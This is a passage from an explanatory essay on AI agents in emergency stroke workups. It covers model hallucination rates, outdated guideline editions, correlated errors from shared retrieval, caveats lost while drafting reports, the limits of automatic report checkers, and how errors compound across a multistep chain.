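The researchers also counted cases with at least one hallucination (invented content) and cases with at least one omission. With the framework, the average across models fell from 33.6 to 20.6 percent of cases for hallucinations and from 38.5 to 24.5 percent for omissions. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest published rates with the framework, 10.9 percent for hallucinations and 14.7 percent for omissions. The researchers think such rates may be acceptable for decision support. That seems reasonable only if a doctor checks every case, because even at DeepSeek-R1's rate,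 about one case in nine would contain something invented. In one published failure, the model identified the relevant details but invented something that led it to the wrong treatment.

The four answer options also don't distinguish thrombectomy alone from thrombectomy with thrombolysis, a difference that matters clinically. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend giving thrombolysis as quickly as possible to patients who are eligible for both treatments, without delaying thrombectomy to see whether the drug works. The Shanghai researchers counted patients who had both treatments in the thrombectomy group. An answer of "thrombectomy" could therefore count as correct for a patient who also needed thrombolysis, even though she would not get the drug if the answer were followed literally. The options also didn't include "not enough information".

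The test cases were tidier than real emergencies. The researchers excluded patients who had incomplete information or competing urgent conditions, or who refused or stopped treatment. These and other exclusions removed 14 percent of the cases screened at the first hospital and 23 percent at the second. The excluded patients probably include many of the irregular cases where an agent's flexibility would be most useful. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say the final decision should stay with a physician. They also want future studies to test safeguards such as deferring the decision when information is missing.

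### Doctors with and without the recommendations

The Shanghai researchers then tested whether DeepSeek-R1's output helped doctors. Twelve physicians (five junior, five senior and two experts) from four Chinese cities and provinces assessed 161 newly enrolled patients. For patients randomly assigned to the AI group, the physicians received the model's recommendation and reasoning along with the usual case materials. The researchers treated the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team as the correct answer.

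Treatment decisions were correct 73.1 percent of the time without the model and 88.6 percent with it. The less experienced doctors improved most. Junior doctors who didn't specialize in stroke went from 60.0 to 84.6 percent, and senior nonspecialists from 66.7 to 85.0 percent. The experts showed no significant gain, probably because they already did well.

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the study's design. In one, a single doctor assesses each case once. In the other, the analysis has one observation per doctor per case. The reported odds ratio for a correct decision is 2.86, with a confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60. An interval that narrow would be very hard to get from 161 decisions, but it is about what one would expect from 1,932, the total if all twelve doctors judged every case. The improvement is probably real, but the precision of the estimate depends on which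 description is correct.

Average accuracy also doesn't show what happened when the model was wrong. The average could rise because the model corrected many poor decisions by junior doctors, even if it persuaded other doctors to abandon good ones. The doctors worked from case materials rather than in a live emergency, so the study doesn't show whether the recommendations would save time or improve patients' recovery.

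### Correct measurements and old rules

The Shanghai framework cites the 2019 American guideline in its longer series of steps. That guideline was still in force when the researchers finished collecting cases in May 2025. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced it in January 2026, with important changes for patients who arrive late or have extensive early damage.

Smith quotes the old rules for late arrivals in a summary of the 2019 edition for emergency physicians. That edition recommended thrombectomy between 6 and 16 hours for patients who met the criteria of the DAWN or DEFUSE-3 trial. Between 16 and 24 hours, it made a weaker recommendation, only for patients who met the DAWN criteria. The table compares the two editions for patients with a blocked internal carotid or M1, an NIHSS of at least 6 and little or no earlier disability.

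| Time and ASPECTS | 2019 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 hours, 6 to 10 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Up to 6 hours, 3 to 5 | Outside the main recommendation | Recommended |
| Up to 6 hours, 0 to 2 | Outside the main recommendation | Reasonable for selected patients under 80 without serious swelling |
| 6 to 16 hours, 6 to 10 | Recommended if the patient meets DAWN or DEFUSE-3 criteria | Recommended without those criteria |
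| 16 to 24 hours, 6 to 10 | Reasonable if the patient meets DAWN criteria | Recommended without those criteria |
| 6 to 24 hours, 3 to 5 | No separate rule; the trial criteria apply | Recommended for selected patients under 80 without serious swelling |

Suppose the invented patient had an ASPECTS of 4 and a core of 80 mL instead, and both measurements were correct. Her core would be above the DEFUSE-3 limit of 70 mL, and DAWN's limits were even stricter. An agent using the 2019 rule would report that she doesn't qualify for thrombectomy. But she is 72, so she could get a strong recommendation for it under the 2026 rule if her scan showed no serious swelling. She could therefore miss a treatment that current guidance recommends, even though the agent's report contained accurate measurements and cited a genuine guideline.

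An outdated rule can also make an unrelated error more harmful. The invented patient's original values qualify her under both editions. But if movement spoiled her perfusion scan, an agent using the 2019 rule couldn't establish that she met the trial criteria and might wait for another scan, which the 2026 rule doesn't require.

Prabhakaran and colleagues justify the smaller role of perfusion with the AURORA pooled analysis. In the 6-to-24-hour window, it found no evidence that thrombectomy worked differently in patients chosen by perfusion volumes than in those chosen by other criteria. The change for large cores is based on newer trials, five of six of which found a benefit for patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 who arrived within six hours. In the large-core trials, 19.5 percent of patients became functionally independent after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5 percent after medical treatment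 alone. Because these patients still have a poor outlook, the guideline calls for discussing with the patient or family what they would want.

An exploratory analysis of one of these trials, SELECT2, suggests that patients with at least 26 mL of severely darkened tissue on the plain CT get no functional benefit from thrombectomy and have more complications. ASPECTS doesn't measure this volume, so an agent given only the score couldn't check for it.

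Outdated evidence can lead to too much treatment as well as too little. An earlier pooled analysis found that 58.2 percent of patients with M2 occlusions recovered well after thrombectomy, compared with 39.7 percent without it. Two recent trials, ESCAPE-MeVO and DISTAL, found no benefit from thrombectomy for occlusions in medium and distal vessels. An agent that retrieved only the pooled analysis could recommend thrombectomy for patients for whom the current guideline advises against it.

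Old rules can reach an agent through a model's training, a developer's instructions, a hospital's document collection or a web search. Practical Neurology's *Mechanical Thrombectomy*, for example, describes using scans to rule out a large stroke (a score below 6), which fits the old rules. To avoid mixing editions, a hospital could remove superseded documents from its collection and store the edition and date with every passage. Developers would also have to update their instructions, because a current document collection doesn't correct an old rule in those instructions.

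The test cases need updating too. A patient with an ASPECTS of 4 who arrived nine hours after onset in 2019 may have had only medical treatment, which was correct under the guideline at the time. A model that applied the 2026 rule would lose a point on that case. This could affect many cases like those from Shanghai, because at least half the patients at the first hospital were assessed six hours or more after onset.

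### When models share the same evidence

Retrieval could keep the rules current, but it can also lead different models to the same mistake. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the questions included images, and few would resemble a stroke decision.

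Each model answered each question once without help and once with a report. One fixed program prepared the report by extracting the key concepts from the question, searching the reference site Radiopaedia and summarizing what it found. All 34 models received the same report for a given question, so any misleading statement in it reached all of them.

| Measure | Without the report | With the report |
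|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that answered correctly | 74% | 81% |
| Median share that chose the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions where the most popular answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Questions with at least 80% agreement but fewer than 40% correct | 1 | 3 |

The report raised the models' average accuracy but didn't reduce the number of wrong majority votes. A majority vote would have been right on 149 questions with the report and 153 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. With the report, agreement on a correct answer increased for 95 questions, and agreement on a wrong answer increased for 11. In the worst cases, the share of models answering correctly fell by 79 percentage points.

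Smaller models gained the most. Gemma-3-4B rose from 51 to 71 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88 to 84 percent, though that decline could be due to chance. The report may add little to the information a strong model can already produce, and if it is misleading, it may change more of that model's correct answers to wrong ones.

A stroke service might run two models and treat their agreement as confirmation. If both receive the same passage from the 2019 guideline, they could agree that the patient with a core of 80 mL doesn't qualify for thrombectomy. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had searched separately, though both searches could still return the 2019 guideline. Longer explanations wouldn't help a reader find the error either. When the models had the report, correct and incorrect answers were almost equally long, with medians of 660 and 668 tokens.

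Farajiamiri and colleagues also report that 72 percent of 572 incorrect outputs had moderate or high potential for clinical harm. The tests had exactly 572 wrong options, three for each of 104 questions and four for each of 65, so the 72 percent figure appears to describe the answers the models could have chosen rather than the errors they made. It is also weak evidence about harm because the three radiologists who rated the options agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict.

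### More searching and more agents

Agents that search for their own evidence don't necessarily make better recommendations. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) compared seven designs on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil. The simplest was a language model with no tools, and others could search the web or the medical database PubMed. The most elaborate created its own specialist agents and passed their draft to a fact-checking agent.

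Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,147 criteria for judging the answers, using the clinic's treatment decisions, which the tested systems didn't receive. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points. A case's score was the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the total for the positive criteria. For example, if a case had two positive criteria worth 10 and 5 points, an answer that met only the 10-point one and made an error worth −5 would score (10 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.33.

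The best system, the most elaborate design running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1, so it missed a substantial share of what the criteria required. The score is not the percentage of its recommendations that were correct, since one answer could satisfy many criteria and fail others. The criteria could also be wrong, because a language model wrote them and the clinic's decisions reflect local practice.

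Search tools and additional agents helped some models and harmed others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, did worse when it could search the web or PubMed. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that an agent with a search tool has more ways to fail, because it must decide when to search, write a good query, judge the sources and apply them to the patient. Newer models seemed to handle these steps better.

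An oncologist then checked ten answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the most elaborate design, and found 75 errors:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Correct recommendation with a wrong justification | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real reference that didn't support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
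| Reference to a document that doesn't exist | 2 |

These errors remained after the fact-checking agent had checked the answers. That agent could search for evidence, but it didn't receive the earlier agents' search results or reasoning. The proportions are rough because a single oncologist reviewed only ten answers. Checking that each reference exists would have caught only 2 of the 14 reference errors, because the other 12 references were real. The oncologist's review took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per case, which is far too long for a stroke team.

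### A correct citation for the wrong patient value

Suppose the agent counts two hours from when the neighbor found the hypothetical patient, recommends thrombolysis, and cites the 2026 guideline's rule for the first 4.5 hours. A reviewer who opened the citation would find nothing wrong with it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The document exists | Yes |
| It is the current edition | Yes |
| The passage recommends thrombolysis within 4.5 hours for eligible patients | Yes |
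| Two hours is less than 4.5 hours | Yes |
| She was last known well two hours ago | No, nine hours ago |

The guideline citation supports the "if... then" rule, but only the patient's record can show that she meets the condition. The recommendation therefore needs to cite the guideline for the rule and the record for each patient value, such as the daughter's statement for the time the patient was last known well. Without the record citations, a genuine guideline citation could make the recommendation look more reliable than it is.

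The wrong time can also affect the search. An agent that searches for treatment two hours after onset will probably retrieve passages about the first few hours and miss the late-window rules that might have prompted a second look. Developers could avoid this by giving the agent all the relevant rules, early and late, for every patient. The guideline's main section on thrombectomy for adults has only eight recommendations, so they would easily fit in the model's instructions along with their notes.

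## Drafting the report

In step 5, the last step of the example, the language model writes up the results. For the invented patient, it has an ASPECTS of 8, a left M1 occlusion, two perfusion volumes, the times from her chart and a recommendation for thrombectomy. The stroke team will read the report in a hurry, so it has to be short, and the model must choose what to leave out. The model can introduce an error at this point even if every tool has worked correctly.

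### What the draft must keep

| Detail | In the tool records | Possible drafting error |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Core 20 mL | "Core 200 mL" |
| Unit | Mismatch 90 mL | "Mismatch 90 percent" |
| Side | Left M1 occlusion | "Right M1 occlusion" |
| Negation | No bleeding | "Bleeding on plain CT" |
| Uncertainty | A warning about the perfusion curves | The volumes without the warning |
| Test not done | No MRI | "MRI unremarkable" |

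The side of the stroke is easy to get wrong because the patient's weakness is on the right and her clot is on the left, so a good report contains both "right" and "left". A missing test may be the hardest detail to keep, since there is no result to copy and the report reads more smoothly if it doesn't mention the test.

Ordinary software can copy numbers, units and sides (left or right) from the tool records into a template, so the language model never retypes them. But the template needs a place for every detail. *MedScribe* (2026) tested a CT-reporting agent with its language model replaced by rule-based text. Disease classification was about as accurate, but the reports failed on which side the findings were on.

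### Inherited errors and new ones

Suppose the true ischemic core is 20 mL and the report gives 85 mL. If the perfusion software returned 85 mL, the language model copied the error into the draft, but if the software returned 20 mL, the model introduced the error while writing. The report reads the same either way, but the hospital would have to fix a different part of the system in each case.

Many tests of drafted reports don't separate errors in reading the image from errors in writing the text, because the same system does both. In an exploratory review of 22 drafts, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found incorrect or unsupported content in 13 and missed major findings in 15. The drafts contained less invented content when the system was given the correct diagnoses, taken from the reference reports, so many of the errors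 probably began with reading the images. The sample is small, and the review was not a formal blinded study.

Models invent content much less often when they only rearrange existing text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model moved the contents of filed reports into templates. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. Among the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type, the main error was incomplete copying in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports, and invention in 1 X-ray and 3 CT reports. A stroke agent that writes from tool records might also omit more than it invents, though writing an impression (the short conclusion of a radiology report) takes more judgment than filling in a template.

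In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to make such judgments. In October 2026, six agents worked through 48 invented scenarios, writing follow-up entries, drafts for tumor conferences and summaries of who knew about a finding. Most scenarios also had a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. All the material was text, so no agent had to interpret a scan.

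Without added safeguards, 19.4 percent of runs had at least one high-severity error, such as naming the wrong side or falsely ruling out a diagnosis. The rate was 7.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 27.1 percent for GLM-5.3. It still averaged 14.9 percent in runs without a misleading document. The most common kind of serious error, at 30 percent of the total, was a statement that was more certain than its source or contradicted it on whether a finding was present. These rates come from scenarios designed to be difficult, so they don't predict how often agents would err in a hospital.

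Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, list "hallucinations 44%, misdiagnoses 55%, missing details 66%" from a review of nine studies of drafted reports. These percentages match four, five and six out of nine, so they probably count studies that found each problem rather than faulty reports.

Errors also differ greatly in importance. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports that researchers had deliberately altered. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. In a stroke report, an invented sinus infection would probably do little harm, but dropping the word "no" before "bleeding" could keep the patient from getting thrombolysis.

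### How a caveat disappears

Suppose the perfusion record for the invented patient contains the failed analysis described earlier. The draft could change it like this:

- **Before:** "Estimated core 85 mL, poor arterial curve."
- **After:** "Large established infarct."

"Established" adds the claim that the tissue is certainly dead, which the record doesn't support, and her true core is only 20 mL. The other changes look like ordinary editing, since "large" is easier to grasp than a volume and a note about a curve may seem too technical for a summary.

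A doctor who read the original sentence would have a reason to open the perfusion maps. The new one gives no warning to follow up and no volume to compare with the ASPECTS of 8, a score that fits poorly with a large infarct. If the impression continues "with left M1 occlusion", it states a reliable finding and a doubtful one with equal confidence. Fluent writing makes this worse because nothing in the style distinguishes strong evidence from weak. An agent's explanation can similarly hide that the agent revised its answer.

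A safer version would be "Perfusion software estimated a core of 85 mL, but the arterial curve was poor and the volume is unreliable." The extra words could affect whether the patient gets a thrombectomy.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often language models lose such caveats. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a disease. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for patients. With ordinary instructions, the models kept only 33 to 55 percent of the marked conditions. Of those, 34 to 46 percent kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 45 percent became definite statements.

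Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was only 63 percent. The models did worse on the patient versions than on the clinical summaries. Yet one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly classified the certainty of 78 percent of phrases when asked directly, so it could often recognize a caveat that it might still drop while writing.

Stronger models may do better than these three. More than a third of the marked phrases were plain negations, so the figures don't measure hedged findings alone. The phrases were extracted automatically, and human reviewers judged the extraction correct in 82 percent of the cases they checked.

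Polishing a finished draft can cause the same problem. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a system for chest X-ray reports, the language model that refined the text sometimes changed the interpretation or certainty of a finding. An agent that edits its own report should compare the final version with the tool records rather than with an earlier draft, which may already have lost a caveat.

### A stroke platform that writes reports

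*A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* (Brzus, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) describes a stroke system that takes raw MRI scans and produces a written report. The system is a fixed pipeline rather than an agent, and it is designed to predict lasting cognitive problems, not to choose emergency treatment.

The platform selects usable images, aligns them to a standard brain and outlines the infarct. Other models use the infarct's location to predict whether the patient will be impaired on each of 28 cognitive measures. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then helps write the report. It receives structured results without the patient's identity, but not the scans or clinical notes. Fixed templates supply most of the text. The language model handles each section separately, under instructions not to add clinical insights, and software checks the format. The whole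 process takes about two minutes on average.

Brzus and colleagues tested the imaging steps on 160 patients and the predictions on the 153 who had cognitive results. In the 57 patients with hand-drawn outlines for comparison, the software found 93 percent of infarcts of at least 1 mL. The predictions ranged from excellent to worse than chance. For the Token Test, which measures language comprehension, the model correctly classified 73 percent of impaired patients but only 55 percent of unimpaired ones.

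The researchers evaluated the report text separately from the predictions. A technical review of all 153 reports found that they matched the pipeline's results and contained no invented content. A stroke neurologist also read 30 reports and found no errors that would affect care. The researchers call this review independent, but the initials they give for the neurologist, ADB, match those of coauthor Aaron D. Boes. Even though neither review found errors, the true error rate could still be about 2 percent given the size of the technical review, and nearly 10 percent given the size of the neurologist's.

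These reviews show that the text matched the pipeline's output, but they don't establish whether that output was correct. On the Token Test, the prediction model wrongly classified 45 percent of unimpaired patients as impaired, and a report that repeated such an error would pass the technical review. The report also presents each prediction as either low or high risk. This label removes the uncertainty before the language model starts writing, so even a perfect draft couldn't convey it.

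The last two pages of each report are written for patients and families in simple language. These readers have little basis for questioning a "high risk" label, and Du and colleagues found that models preserved uncertainty least well in patient versions. Brzus and colleagues say they do not yet advocate clinical use of the outcome predictions. The report does show the infarct outline on the scan, so a doctor can check it directly.

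### What an automatic check can find

Many report checkers compare the draft with the results it came from. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) describes one for liver CT. One program outlines possible tumors, another calculates their sizes, and a language model writes the report. The checker then looks up each number from the report in the calculated results and flags any it can't find there.

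Applied to the invented patient's core, such a check would work like this:

| True core | Tool result | Draft | Check | Is the draft right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mL | 20 mL | 20 mL | Passes | Yes |
| 20 mL | 20 mL | 85 mL | Flags a mismatch | No |
| 20 mL | 85 mL | 85 mL | Passes | No |
| 20 mL | 85 mL | 20 mL | Flags a mismatch | Yes |

The checker never receives the true core volume, so it can detect only a difference between the draft and the tool result. If the tool is wrong, the checker passes a draft that repeats the error and flags one that gives the correct volume. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't validate the outlines. Only 68.9 percent of the liver lesions their software marked were real, and a report could still give traceable measurements for the rest. They didn't measure the accuracy of the reports.

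Other checkers look for contradictions within the report. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) has a model check whether the conclusion is consistent with the findings, without giving it the scan. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a checker flagged 90 of 638 reports, 80 of them for apparent mismatches between or within sections. Such a check could catch "large established infarct" if the findings still included an ASPECTS of 8. It would probably miss the error if the draft had left out the score or the ASPECTS tool had also been wrong.

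False alarms are a serious problem too. Yi and colleagues cite a test on 200 reports in which GPT-4 found 82 percent of clinically significant errors and correctly passed 92 percent of reports without one. They put the error rate in radiologists' reports at 3 to 5 percent. At 4 percent, 40 of every 1,000 reports would contain errors. GPT-4 would flag about 33 of those and 77 correct reports, so only 30 percent of its warnings would be right. Another system in their review used separate steps to extract statements, detect errors and verify them. This raised the share of correct warnings from 6.3 to 15.9 percent, which still leaves about five false alarms for every real error it flagged.

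Eminovic and colleagues tested checks that run before an agent can save its text. With fixed rules, such as that a cited source must exist and be current, the share of runs with a serious error fell from 19.4 to 16.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model that compared each statement with the available documents lowered the share to 13.2 percent. Only about a third of the combined system's blocks were justified, but the agents could revise and resubmit blocked text.

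Even with both checks, 17.4 percent of runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened that document, and many cited it, so a missing source was rarely the problem. A stronger checker model didn't reduce errors further in the two agents tested. Eminovic and colleagues infer that the remaining errors came from misleading information that looked well supported. In stroke care, a wrong core volume from approved software would also look well supported.

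### After filing

Once the report is in the patient's record, other people and programs reuse it. A ward doctor may copy its impression into a progress note, and the discharge summary may repeat it weeks later. Each rewrite can add errors. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on checking discharge summaries, reports an average of 2.91 errors per document written by language models and 1.82 per document written by physicians. Both models and physicians could also repeat an error from the original report.

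Hospitals and researchers also use language models to extract data from reports. In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports* (Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2025), models recorded whether each of ten findings was present. On 100 consecutive reports from a German stroke center, GPT-4o identified 98 percent of the findings present. Detailed definitions raised the share of its recorded findings that were correct from 83 to 95 percent. They helped most with fresh infarcts, because GPT-4o had sometimes counted old infarcts as fresh.

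GPT-4o did much worse with uncertain findings. On a five-point scale from certainly absent to certainly present, it correctly classified 91 percent of the definite findings but only 7 of the 20 uncertain ones. The main accuracy figures exclude findings that the report described only as "possible", so they give little information about how well the model handles caveats.

Two of the study's rules could make a drafting error permanent. A finding that the report doesn't mention counts as absent, so if the invented patient's perfusion scan had failed and the draft omitted it, the database would record "no perfusion deficit". When the findings and the impression contradict each other, extraction uses the impression, so "large established infarct" would override the careful wording in the findings. Both rules are reasonable ways to make extraction consistent, but they rely on a complete report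 and a sound impression.

Stroke registries, which hospitals use for research and quality control, collect similar data. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight items from 2,416 thrombectomy reports. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with registry staff on 94.8 percent of values overall. Its accuracy was only 85 to 87 percent for the NIHSS and the site of the occlusion, which are both very important in stroke. These figures include only cases in which the model gave a usable answer, so they may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

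The staff's entries contained errors too. Experts reviewed 20 disagreements between the staff and the model for each item, and sided with the model in 95 percent of those about the NIHSS. For balloon treatment of arteries inside the skull, they sided with the staff in 95 percent, probably because doctors described that procedure in many different ways. A registry could use the model for some items and have staff enter the others.

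Extraction tests like these measure whether the database matches the report, so copying an incorrect core volume of 85 mL would count as a success. Wihl and colleagues note that researchers can also use extracted findings to train programs that detect occlusions or calculate ASPECTS. If the original score came from faulty software, a program trained on it could learn the same fault from what appears to be a radiologist's finding. To prevent this, a hospital could file each tool's structured record, including any warnings, with the report.

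## How errors combine over the whole workup

A hospital considering an agent for the stroke workup would want to know how often the whole chain ends in the right decision. The usual estimate multiplies the accuracies of the steps. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Systems*, do this for a radiology workflow in which five agents work in sequence. If each is right 95 percent of the time, the whole workflow is right only 77 percent of the time:

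0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

That would mean a wrong result for almost one patient in four. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only under conditions that a stroke workup doesn't meet.

### What the multiplication assumes

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the conditions. The steps must fail independently of one another, and the final answer must be correct if and only if every step is correct. For a stroke workup, the second condition means that nobody catches any errors and that every error makes the final decision wrong. That condition fails for the invented patient, because an NIHSS of 12 instead of 16 would not change her treatment.

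*GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on automated clinical workflows, does the same calculation with a measured rate. Single calls from one program to another succeeded 97.08 percent of the time. If failures were independent, five calls in a row would all succeed about 86 percent of the time, and ten about 74 percent. The paper offers these figures only as an illustration. Failures often share a cause, such as an outage, and retries or staff fix some of them, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

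A fuller formula makes room for errors that someone catches and errors that don't matter:

chance of a sound result = product over all steps of [1 − e(1 − c)s]

Here e is the step's error rate, c is the chance that a person or a later step catches the error, and s is the chance that an uncaught error changes the decision. With e = 0.05, c = 0.6 and s = 0.5, each step has a 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.01 chance of introducing an error that changes the decision. Over five steps, the chance that no error changes the decision is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 percent.

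These inputs are illustrative, and no study has measured them for a stroke agent. The table shows how much the answer depends on them with the error rate held at 5 percent.

| Errors caught (c) | Uncaught errors that change the decision (s) | Sound result after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 77% |
| 0% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 60% | 100% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 95% |

An agent that works mostly from bare numbers is probably closer to the 10 percent row than to the 60 percent rows, because silent errors are hard to catch.

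For the perfusion step, the MRI comparison by Kim and colleagues gives some evidence about e and s together. RAPID and JLK's program disagreed about eligibility for 19 of 163 patients under the DEFUSE-3 limits and 6 of 123 under the DAWN limits. Eligibility is a yes-or-no question, so one program must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their average error rate was therefore at least 5.8 percent under DEFUSE-3 and at least 2.4 percent under DAWN. The 2.5 percent (0.05 × 0.5) used in the illustration above looks too optimistic for an agent that applies the DEFUSE-3 limits.

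Programs can also differ without affecting many decisions. Thormann and colleagues cite a study by Bushnaq and colleagues in which RapidAI and Viz.ai produced systematically different core volumes, but overall eligibility under the two trials' criteria didn't differ significantly.

The fuller formula still treats each error separately, but two errors that are harmless alone can do harm together. Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) reprints two late-window rules, and only the one for an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 requires an age below 80. If the agent records the invented patient's ASPECTS as 5 instead of 8, she still qualifies because she is 72. If it instead records her age as 82, she still qualifies because the age limit doesn't apply at an ASPECTS of 8. If it makes both mistakes, she no longer qualifies.

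### Errors that fall on the same patients

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying their success rates gives a 25 percent chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the true chance is 50 percent. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, it is zero. Someone who knew only the two success rates couldn't tell these cases apart.

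For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the exact relationship is

chance that both are right = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two successes. If both steps are 95 percent accurate, the chance is 90.25 percent when they are unrelated, 92.6 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 95 percent when they always fail together.

By the same reasoning, between 75 and 95 percent of patients in the five-step example have a clean workup. The share is 75 percent if no patient has more than one error, because the errors are then spread over 5 × 5 = 25 percent of patients, and 95 percent if all the errors fall on the same 5 percent. The familiar 77 percent is therefore close to the worst case, provided that each step is still 95 percent accurate within the chain.

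Lin and colleagues also give a formula that is always exact for the chance that every step is right. It multiplies the steps' accuracies, each measured only in patients for whom all the earlier steps went right. In stroke, these would tend to be the easier patients, who lay still and had complete records, so a step would probably be more accurate in them than in all patients.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple multiplication directly, though not in medicine. Nineteen language models worked through chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated business software. For chains of two, the success rate predicted by multiplication was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate. For chains of 20, multiplication predicted 41.4 percent success, but the models achieved 74.4 percent. These figures exclude two groups of tasks that included many chains no model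 completed.

Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. A model that handled the early tasks in a simulated setting tended to handle the later ones too, so failures clustered. The grading of long chains also skipped some intermediate checks, so a chain could pass despite an error that would have failed a single task. Skipping these checks lowers s in the fuller formula. The simple product was far too pessimistic in this test, but how much of the gap came from clustering can't be determined from it.

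Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. Steps were more likely to succeed when earlier steps had gone well, and multiplying the separate accuracies underestimated the success rate of all but the shortest runs. In chains of written questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, so errors don't always cluster.

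A chain can also do worse than the product of its parts' accuracies. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) describes a system that assigns parts of a job to different language models. Multiplying the parts' accuracies gave a prediction of 77.5 percent, but the system achieved 25 percent. The baseline came from a pilot with only 21 tasks, and the paper reports a confounding factor. Still, no pattern of overlap among the errors could have produced a drop this large if each part had been as accurate in the chain as it was separately. Either the parts did worse inside the chain, perhaps because they received bad inputs, or the two measurements weren't comparable.

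Bad inputs are a realistic danger in the stroke workup. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from tax, where an early misclassification can bias later decisions about the tax rate and exemptions. A guideline search that is 95 percent accurate with correct patient values may do much worse if the agent wrongly enters that the stroke began two hours ago.

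### One cause behind several wrong results

When errors cluster in the same patients, more patients have a workup without errors, but the remaining failures are harder to notice. The invented patient's plain CT, angiogram and perfusion scan all come from one scanning session. If she keeps moving during it, the movement can blur the brain tissue that the ASPECTS tool scores, hide small vessels from the occlusion detector and distort the perfusion curves.

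Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 8 percent of patients move badly, and that each of the three tools is wrong for 80 percent of those patients and 4 percent of the others. Each tool is then wrong for about 10 percent of patients overall. The table compares these tools with three that have the same overall error rate but fail independently.

| Results for 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Shared cause |
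|---|---|---|
| All three right | 727 | 815 |
| One or two wrong | 272 | 144 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 41 |

The shared cause gives 88 more patients an error-free workup, but it also raises the number with three wrong results from 1 to 41. A doctor who compared the three results would have some chance of spotting a conflict in the middle row, where at least one result is right. In the bottom row, the results may all support the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

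Movement can skew the results in different directions, since it can hide a core as well as exaggerate a penumbra. Some of the 41 patients would therefore have conflicting results, which would at least give the doctor a reason to look at the images.

Other causes affect different sets of results. Poorly timed contrast can spoil the angiogram and the perfusion scan but not the plain CT, which uses no contrast. Using the wrong patient's chart can corrupt the history, the medication list and any comparison with older scans. Before treating agreement between results as evidence, the agent or the doctor has to check whether a single cause could have made them all wrong. The invented patient's loss of speech and right-sided paralysis are good support for a left M1 occlusion because they don't depend on the scanner. Running a second program on the same blurred angiogram would add much less support.

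### Following the false 85 mL

Now suppose the hypothetical patient lies still, but her weak heart causes the perfusion software to report the false core of 85 mL described earlier. Her other results, including the ASPECTS of 8, are correct.

The false core volume is above the DEFUSE-3 limit of 70 mL, and the resulting mismatch ratio of about 1.3 is also too low. The next step depends on which edition of the guideline is in the agent's document collection.

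| Stage | 2019 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
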